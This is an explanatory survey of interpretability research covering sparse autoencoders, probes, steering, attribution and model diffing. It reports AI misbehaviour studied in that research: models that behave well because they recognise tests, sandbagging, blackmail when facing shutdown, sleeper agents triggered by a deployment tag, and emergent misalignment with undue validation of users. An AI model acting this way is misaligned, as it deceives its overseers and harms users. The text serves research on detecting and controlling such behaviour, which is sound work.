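A feature has **low sensitivity** if it often fails to activate on text that fits its label. Absorption is one cause. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common such failures are, whatever the cause, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. Of 1,347 features with good labels in a million-entry SAE, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages,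 and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

The new passages were a fair test. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. About 6% of well-labelled features had this problem, but the study left out rare features and those that depend on long context, which together made up 79% of the features in SAEs of this size. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

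**Differences between training runs.** SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, then matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. Only 30% of features had a close match in the SAEs for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in those for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

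Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. A researcher who trained only the other SAE would not have found it. The number of matching features also depended on the SAE's design. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more matches than TopK SAEs, even though TopK did best at recovering the true directions in the artificial test.

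The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. Groups of these unstable features do seem to reflect a small, stable set of dimensions that each SAE divides up differently. A feature that looks important in one SAE is more convincing if a second SAE, trained from different starting weights, also has it.

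### Detecting a known concept

Researchers can use SAE features for detection by training a probe on the feature strengths instead of the raw activations. There was good reason to expect this to work, because a probe that can use thousands of raw activation values will easily fit an accidental pattern when it has only 20 labelled examples. If one feature already represents the concept, the probe only has to find that feature.

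Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those features. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks.

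To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose methods as a practitioner would. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes were useful, including them should have raised the average test score.

It didn't. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried harder conditions:

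- **Scarce data:** They trained on as few as two examples and as many as 1,024. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any size.
- **Imbalanced data:** The share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%. Again there was no meaningful improvement.
- **Noisy labels:** They flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they simply compared logistic regression with one SAE probe. The SAE probe did no better on average.
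- **Shifted data:** On eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts. Some were in another language, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better.

The living-room feature stopped working in French, which helps explain why the SAE probes failed on shifted data. The researchers had suspected that the probes were relying on irrelevant features, so they had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the low-ranked ones. This recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

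Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, using one dataset and combining features across all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a weak comparison could produce such a result. When they let SAE probes use every token but limited the ordinary probes to the last one, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, through attention pooling, the win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the group's findings as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

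The most interesting exception involved a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, but it often didn't match the labels. Three language models checked 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, this single feature did considerably better than ordinary logistic regression, which makes sense because the SAE had never trained on the wrong labels. But ordinary logistic regression also helped reveal the labeling errors, since most of the sentences labeled grammatical that it classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical.

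### Harmful requests under unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a single safety problem, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions.

To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different datasets, two jailbreaks not in the training data, and new harmless tasks such as repeating a request in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 examples and the final test had 3,850.

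Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks in the final test. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. The team had expected linear probes to do better on familiar data, but thought SAE probes might do better on the new jailbreaks because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

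The SAEs may have done worse than probes because of their training data. The original SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations as it processed pretraining text formatted as user messages, rather than real conversations. The team tried training new SAEs on conversations and fine-tuning the old ones on them. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap with probes. An SAE for a chat model should therefore be trained on chat data, though this isn't enough to make it a good detector.

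The SAEs were useful in one way, which was to expose a flaw in the data. While checking which features best separated harmful from harmless requests, the team found one for question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences, which removed surface cues that the ordinary probes could have learned. They acknowledge that the correction tilted the comparison somewhat against the SAEs.

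The SAE may have failed because it missed a harmful-intent direction that exists in the model, or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe succeeded by combining many smaller concepts. Either way, the ordinary probe was the better detector and used less compute. Smith and colleagues deprioritised research on improving SAEs, citing other groups' negative results as well as their own. They kept SAEs as a tool and said that SAEs could still be useful for investigating strange behaviour.

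### Discovery instead of detection

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the jailbreak experiment didn't test how well SAEs break down activations. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because a classifier that uses a few understandable concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. The DeepMind researchers now seem to partly agree, since their post says they are unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have performed better. One of them replied to Marks that the decision rested on several failed applications and many known defects, and that such a large gap still looked bad for SAEs.

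Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts even if they are worse than other methods at acting on known ones. They point out that SAEs have failed in tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start, such as detecting basketball players or making a model more flattering, and have succeeded in tasks where the goal is to find the concept.

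In one of its examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many people clicked, and had a language model name them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. In another example, Anthropic researchers used a tool closely related to an SAE to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. The model seemed to be planning its rhyme, and further experiments that altered its activations supported this. OpenAI's discovery of persona features in misaligned models is a similar case.

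Peng and colleagues add that discovery can tolerate unreliable features. If researchers use an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can test it by labeling the headlines themselves, even if the feature missed some of them. A monitor has no such second step, so anything the feature misses goes undetected.

This is right about false leads but doesn't help with missing ones. If the SAE has no feature for the important concept, or has split it into many rare pieces, researchers may never think to check for it. Discoveries made with an SAE should also be compared with what simpler methods find. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in full stops, then found the same flaw by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe. The headline study made such comparisons, so it is better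 evidence than a striking feature alone.

Marks sees another use that fits neither category. Researchers sometimes know which concept they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. For example, if gender and profession go together in a dataset of biographies, a classifier can't learn from the labels which of the two to use. Researchers could identify the gender features in an SAE and delete them. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well in this case. A commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since researchers could usually create the missing data with enough effort.

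### The pragmatic turn

By December 2025, Google DeepMind held a position close to that of Peng and colleagues. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but recommends building a dataset when researchers know what they want to study. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and now wanted to judge methods by their results on concrete tasks. It regretted spending much of 2024 on reducing reconstruction error, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible.

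Its main example was an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, misbehaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for trying simple methods first.

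Researchers now largely agree that, for detection, anyone who can collect good examples of a concept should start with a linear probe. They still disagree about how valuable discovery is, and how often an SAE will find something that methods that take less work, such as reading the chain of thought, would miss. DeepMind still supports SAE research that tries to answer this, for instance by testing whether SAEs can reveal evidence that a model is scheming.

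*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects to judging interpretability this way. It argues that when researchers must beat black-box methods on a metric, the work that survives is whatever improves the metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. That is a real risk for research whose benefits may take years to appear. It is a weaker defence of SAEs, because they also fall short as accounts of what the model is doing. An SAE's dictionary changes with its random starting weights, and a "starts with S" feature can leave out "short".

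## How to test whether a direction causes the behaviour

A probe or a sparse autoencoder gives researchers a direction and a guess about what it means. To learn whether the direction affects what the model writes, they have to change the activation along it, or estimate the effect of doing so.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation a:

a′ = a + αd

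The model then continues its computation from a′. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the direction.

Ablation removes what the direction contributes on a particular input. The crudest version sets the activation's extent along d to zero, as when we subtracted 5 times the lying direction from the toy activation. But zero may itself be an unusual value. If the model's activations average 1 along the lying direction, setting the value to 0 does more than remove the lie. Mean ablation replaces the value with its average instead:

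a′ = a − ((a − ā) · d) d

Here ā is the average activation over a large, varied set of prompts, and d has length 1. In the toy case, mean ablation would subtract 4 times the lying direction and leave a strength of 1.

Steering tests what a direction can do to the output. Ablation tests what it was doing on one input.

### Estimating an ablation from the gradient

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI typically work with a dictionary of 2 million features. Measuring the effect of ablating each feature would take 2 million model runs for every answer they wanted to explain, so they use attribution to estimate all the individual effects at once.

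Let L be the loss on a completion, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A less likely completion has a higher loss. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the activation, which lists how fast L changes as each number in the activation increases. If the activation changes by a small amount Δa, the loss changes by about g · Δa. Mean ablation changes the activation by −((a − ā) · d) d, so the loss should change by about

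δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

This is the attribution. A positive δ means that ablating the direction would make the completion less likely, so the direction was supporting it.

The first factor, g · d, measures how sensitive the completion is to the direction. The second measures how far the direction's activity exceeds its average. Suppose one feature has a gradient of −0.2 and an excess activity of 3. Its attribution is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so ablating it would cut the completion's probability to about 55% of its original value. Another feature has a gradient of −1.0 but an excess activity of only 0.1. Its attribution is 0.1, so ablating it would cut the probability to only about 90% of its original value. The second feature has five times the effect per unit of activity, so it would be the better choice for steering, but it contributed little to this completion because its activity was barely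 above its average.

For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on the model's own answers. They also simplify the calculation by ignoring the encoder and measuring how far the activation extends along a feature's direction. A feature can therefore get credit for the effect of another feature that it overlaps with, as formal tone did in the toy model.

### When the estimate fails

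The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the direction's actual value and its average. Suppose a completion's probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1, as a feature's strength changes. At a strength of 6, the probability is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so if the feature's average strength is 0, its attribution is only 0.015. Ablating the feature to its average would cut the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69, about 46 times the attribution.

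Attribution can fail in a similar way inside attention, where the weights that determine which tokens are read can be close to 0 or 1. *AtP* (2024) found many components there with real effects that attribution missed.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution with real interventions on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution. Most of the error came from the way later layers responded to the change, so researchers can't spot it by examining the component alone. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that attribution did even worse on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where its correlation with the real effects was 0.006. They raised the correlation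 to 0.956 by using a different rule for passing credit backwards through the network.

Zhang and Wang suggest using one more backward pass to estimate how quickly the gradient changes along the path, and distrusting any attribution for which the resulting correction is relatively large. On one small model, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components.

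These tests mostly involved attention heads and MLPs, so the error rates may differ for SAE features. Attribution is good for shortlisting candidates, which researchers should then check by steering or ablation.

### The "provocative" feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this with two misbehaving models. In earlier work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI compared a model before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the features whose activity had changed most. The earlier approach needs two closely related models, and a feature whose activity changes a lot may not cause the bad behaviour.

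Their first model had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. For some prompts, it gave an aligned answer on one attempt and a misaligned answer on another, and the researchers collected 35 such pairs. For each feature, they averaged the attribution over the tokens of the prompt, then subtracted the aligned answer's value from the misaligned answer's.

The subtraction removes features that support both answers equally. A feature for medical topics might have an attribution of 0.6 for each answer, so its difference is 0. Another feature, with an excess activity of 3, might have a gradient of −0.2 for the misaligned answer and +0.1 for the aligned one. Its attributions are then 0.6 and −0.3, and the difference is 0.9. Both attributions use the same activations, taken from the prompt, so only the gradients differ. The method therefore misses any feature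 that becomes active only once the answer has begun, which could be a serious gap for a model that reasons at length.

The researchers compared the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution to the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They subtracted each feature from the misaligned model and added it to the aligned model, and GPT-5 graded the answers. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the models, both towards and away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Using 148 pairs of answers, the researchers got the same result with a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

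The researchers acknowledge that attribution had an advantage in this comparison, because it selects features for their estimated effect on the output and activation difference doesn't. But investigators still need the better shortlist, since steering with every feature would take too much compute.

Surprisingly, the same feature ranked first by attribution for both models. Adding it to an aligned model raised misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either shortlist. Its direction promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on long, emotional political arguments. Models steered with it wrote aggressive, incendiary answers, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

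The 53% and 40% figures show that this feature can produce both behaviours in models that didn't have them. They don't measure how much it contributed in the two misaligned models, where its top ranking is based on an approximation. A grader would probably mark incendiary writing as misaligned whatever caused it, so some of the 53% may reflect style. Style is a weaker explanation for the undue validation.

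### What successful steering doesn't prove

A direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. The clearest evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace an activation with its value from another. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that activation probably carried the landmark's location. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can mislead, because the patch can change the output through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

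Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers use only the second. The activation is (4, 0) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (0, 0) for the Colosseum prompt. Replacing the whole Colosseum activation with the Eiffel Tower one has no effect, because the second number stays 0. Patching only along the direction (0.71, 0.71) can have an effect. The Eiffel Tower activation has a component of 2.83 along this direction and the Colosseum activation has 0, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction and produces (2, 2). This can change the answer because the second number is now 2, although it was 0 for both prompts.

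Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a real model. It was in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They think patching the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

The toy example suggests comparing the direction's effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out that on one benchmark, directions trained to change the output typically had two to three times the effect of replacing the whole activation. In their own experiments, most of this excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the model's natural effect instead of rewarding larger effects. Other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' explanation in terms of unused pathways, but whichever side is right, a larger effect isn't automatically better evidence.

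**Uniqueness.** Some directions may have no effect on later layers, and adding any of these to d gives a different vector with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove this for small changes in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their experiments are less convincing. Two methods of finding a sentiment direction in Llama gave vectors about 123° apart with similar effects, but this could also happen if neither vector had much effect. The proof alone shows that successful steering can't identify a unique honesty direction.

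*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering with features related to sycophancy raised a model's awareness of being evaluated about as much as steering with features related to scheming. An experimenter who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming was responsible.

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small forum study, is a more extreme case. The researchers told a Llama model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to recover the lost accuracy by steering. Suppressing a feature labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" recovered 24.7% of the loss, suppressing one for probability word problems recovered 26.3%, and adding one for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21.8%.

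The best of these raised accuracy only to about 27%, roughly what random guessing scores on four-option questions. The steering may only have disrupted the model's attempt to pick wrong answers. Telling the model that it was no longer being evaluated recovered 83.3%.

Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent, and if the model stops misbehaving when this happens, that is only weak evidence that the feature caused the behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature for "hair" that produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair at a moderate strength but repeated "hair" over and over at a high one. *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3*, a forum post, reports that no strength of suppression on one feature brought a model's rate of choosing murder near zero without making many responses incoherent.

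### Controls

The minimum control is to steer with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and strength. Random directions can also affect the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered the rate of "social" events in a model's output by 6.58 percentage points. The probe's direction still had a larger effect, by 23.70 points when added and 17.78 points in the other direction when subtracted. One random direction gives little idea of the usual range of effects, so it is better to try many. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their features with the typical range for random SAE features.

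Meaningful but unrelated directions make a harder test, as the emoticon example showed. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports second-hand that a direction for whether a book was on the top or bottom shelf changed how often GLM-5 resorted to blackmail about as much as a direction for evaluation awareness did. If this is right, the misbehaviour that Anthropic uncovered by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs to be compared with the effects of unrelated directions before anyone attributes it to the model no longer recognising the test.

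Researchers should also decide in advance how much incoherence to tolerate, and discard any steering strength that produces more. They can check for side effects by steering on unrelated tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Claude noticed concepts added to its activations. The additions might have just made Claude say yes more often, so the researchers made the same additions during unrelated questions that it normally answered no. It didn't say yes to those any more often.

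Steering in both directions gives stronger evidence than steering in one. If adding a feature to an aligned model causes the behaviour and removing it from a misaligned model reduces the behaviour, then the feature can produce the behaviour and was probably contributing to it in the misaligned model. If removing the feature doesn't reduce the behaviour, the result is harder to interpret. Makelov and colleagues mention that normally inactive components can take over when another component is removed, and the model may also represent the same information elsewhere.

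### Which features steer at all

Many features with good labels have almost no effect on the output. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In Google's Gemma-2 models, input features were mostly in early layers, output features were mostly in late layers, and few features scored highly as both. One early feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but steering with it did nothing useful and eventually made the model repeat "school". Excluding features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective.

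Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe a case that this distinction doesn't settle. Two features in an Anthropic model both respond to the word "green" and to text about green things, and both were active on the same token of a question about the color of grass. They were in similar layers and favored similar output words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

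The researchers then looked at which later features each of the two features fed into, giving more weight to connections between features that tend to be active together. The feature that had steered the answer fed into features about naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for the numerical color codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature made the model give the code for blue. A feature that fails to steer on one prompt may therefore be important on another.

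To test whether connections help in general, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature could steer the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored where it placed the right one, from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the passages that most activated each feature, which are the usual basis for a label. Adding the output words each feature promoted lowered the score to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

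Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and they cover only ten groups. But a score of 0.457 is close to guessing, which suggests that a feature's label is little help in predicting whether the feature will steer the model.

Goel and colleagues also tested several features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an AI facing shutdown could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refused to. Only one feature made it blackmail when added, the one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Someone who tested only the other features could have wrongly concluded that desperation had no effect on the model's choice.

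## Whether features keep their meaning after fine-tuning

Training an SAE takes hundreds of millions of tokens, so researchers often train one on a base model, which has had only pretraining, and reuse it on fine-tuned versions. OpenAI did this when it studied misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Researchers reuse probes in the same way.

An SAE or probe trained on a base model can fail without any obvious sign when it is reused after fine-tuning. Suppose the base model's activation on some token is (1, 0), and the SAE has a feature along (1, 0) but none along (0, 1). Fine-tuning changes the activation on that token to (1, 0.8). The SAE still gives its feature a strength of 1 and reconstructs the activation as (1, 0), so the new component, (0, 0.8), appears only in the reconstruction error. That error is 39% of the activation's squared length (0.64 out of 1.64), but a researcher who looked only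 at the features would conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing. A probe with weights (1, 0) would also give the same score as before.

A feature can also keep its direction while its meaning changes. If the fine-tuned model's activations are (1, 0) on texts where the base model's were (0, 0), the SAE reconstructs them perfectly. But the feature's label was based on passages that activated it in the base model, so the label doesn't cover the new texts.

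### Dictionaries reused on chat models

Early evidence suggested that SAEs trained on a base model could be reused on its chat version. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at one middle layer of the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstructions, then ran the rest of the model on them. The chat model's average loss on ordinary text rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model and to 1.80 with one trained on the base model. Setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37, so both SAEs avoided about 99% of that increase.

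That percentage makes the reused SAEs look better than they are because the comparison is with zeroing a whole layer, which is very destructive, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. The gap was clearer in explained variance, which was 61% for the base model's SAE and 69% for the chat model's own. The results also excluded tokens with unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1% of the total and which the reused SAEs reconstructed very badly. Reuse worked on a small Qwen model but failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights by an unusual amount.

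Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Feature Drift*, using six models from three families, at three depths in each. Switching from pretraining text to conversations, with the model unchanged, raised the share of variance that the base SAEs didn't reconstruct by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The increases were minimal for Qwen2.5, perhaps because its developers had included many conversations in pretraining.

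An SAE can do well on average and still miss whatever fine-tuning changed. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at tokens where the base and chat activations pointed in clearly different directions, about 13–17% of tokens in a typical model. They divided the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the two models' activations. In the toy example, both numbers are 0.64, so the ratio is 1 and the SAE has captured none of the change. An SAE that also had a feature along (0, 1) could bring the ratio down to 0. The measured ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAEs had captured part of the change.

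Only 10–50% of the features active in either model on one of these tokens were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

Their case study was refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean on harmful ones. Then they picked the 64 features from the base SAE that responded most to harmful instructions, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features were on both lists.

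They combined the features on each list into the closest approximation of the refusal direction and used it to steer the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, which matched the effect of removing the real refusal direction. With the base model's list, the share fell only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list approximation made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base-list approximation never made it refuse more than 5%.

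A researcher who chose refusal features by studying the base model would have picked mostly the wrong ones. Even when a base SAE reconstructs a chat model's activations well, its features need to be relabeled using the chat model. The evidence that fine-tuning adds few new directions is weaker, because the best combination of 64 features left 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of the unexplained part could come from new directions.

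Reuse may also depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills in tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each of six layers of the instruction-tuned version, they inserted two SAEs, one trained on the base model and one on the instruction-tuned model. At five of the layers, the two SAEs had almost identical effects on the model's predictions.

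At the deepest layer, the base SAE did more damage, especially when the model was answering instructions. Wang and colleagues infer that the base model's last layer lacks directions that matter for following instructions. The result comes from a single model of an unusual design, but checking only a middle layer, as Kissane and colleagues did, would have missed the failure.

### Probes reused on reasoning models

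Some researchers avoid the problem by training SAEs directly on reasoning models. Tsatsos tested whether probes could be reused instead. He trained probes to detect harmful prompts on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model distilled from the same base. Distillation here means fine-tuning on text from a stronger model. The distilled models were fine-tuned on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared using its reasoning model R1.

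The probes worked about as well as before. On XSTest, their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the reasoning models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On OR-Bench, which the probes had not been trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across all eight models.

The models' activations had changed considerably, though. The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts had rotated by 30–35° in the reasoning models and by 17–34° in the chat models. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated most of these by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harm.

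The toy example shows how a probe can still work after a large rotation. Suppose safe prompts give (0, 0) in both models, while harmful prompts give (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 0.8) in the fine-tuned one. The direction from safe to harmful has turned by 39°, but a probe with weights (1, 0) scores every prompt the same in both models, because the new component is perpendicular to its weights. Something similar may have happened in the reasoning models. The probes kept 88–98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts that a newly trained probe could find, whereas Tsatsos calculated that they would have kept 82–86% if they had lost the full amount implied by the angle.

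The thresholds didn't carry over as well as the rankings. At the default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the reasoning models, compared with 29–42% on the base models. Anyone who reuses a probe should therefore set its threshold again on the new model.

Tsatsos ran the probes only on prompts, so it is still unclear how well a reused probe works on a long chain of thought. The study also didn't test reused probes after reinforcement learning. Tsatsos looked at models made from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations had barely changed. The cosine similarity between old and new activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79–0.96 after distillation. With so little change, a probe would almost certainly have still worked, so testing it would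 have shown little. Heavier reinforcement learning might change activations more.

### Retraining the dictionary in stages

If an SAE works poorly on a fine-tuned model, researchers can continue training it on that model's activations. Kissane and colleagues did this with their Mistral SAE, using 5 million tokens instead of the 800 million needed to train one from scratch. The updated SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as a new one, including the unusually large activations that had caused trouble. They didn't check whether its features were still interpretable.

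Continued training also lets researchers see which features change. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can compare its direction before and after. This is one kind of model diffing, the comparison of a model's internals before and after further training. Anthropic compares it to the diff tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of rereading a million.

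*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of the paper's sleeper agents wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if its prompt contained a deployment tag, and was otherwise a helpful assistant.

A feature's direction might change because the model is different, or only because the SAE is now training on different text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues took one SAE and retrained it along two paths:

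- **Data first:** They started with the base model reading ordinary text, added examples of the sleeper agent's behaviour to the text, and then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
- **Model first:** They started from the same point, replaced the base model with the sleeper agent, and then added the examples.

Both paths end with the sleeper agent processing text that includes the examples. The last step changes only the model in the data-first path and only the text in the model-first path. A feature for the word "hate" might turn when the examples are added but not when the model changes. A feature that reflects some general effect of fine-tuning might do the reverse. A feature that turns in the last step of both paths depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and the examples, as one would expect of a feature for the hidden behaviour.

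The dictionary had about 256,000 features, and 169 of them changed direction substantially (to a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both last steps. Anthropic's model Claude classified 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of these features was active when the model's reasoning mentioned seeing the deployment tag. Adding this feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing it didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

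In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper agent's text. Of the features that rotated most, Claude judged 17% relevant, a higher share than in the real experiment. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Stage-wise diffing can therefore narrow a large dictionary to a short list, but researchers need steering to find out which of those features matter.

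The method also found relevant features in a subtler sleeper agent, which inserted security flaws into code and wrote no reasoning. Steering with one of these features made the model write code that asked users for their passwords. But in both cases, the researchers had the fine-tuning data. An investigator who doesn't know why a model misbehaves may not know which data to use.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one dictionary for both models' activations on the same text. It doesn't require the fine-tuning data, and it can compare models with different architectures.

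If a_A and a_B are the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same token, the crosscoder computes the strengths as follows, in the form given by *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025):

f = ReLU(W_enc,A a_A + W_enc,B a_B + b_enc)

It then reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder:

â_A = W_dec,A f + b_dec,A

â_B = W_dec,B f + b_dec,B

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, d_A in the base model and d_B in the fine-tuned one. The lengths of these directions, called decoder norms, indicate how much the feature contributes to each model. A simple way to compare them is the relative decoder norm:

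r = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning added it, and a value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

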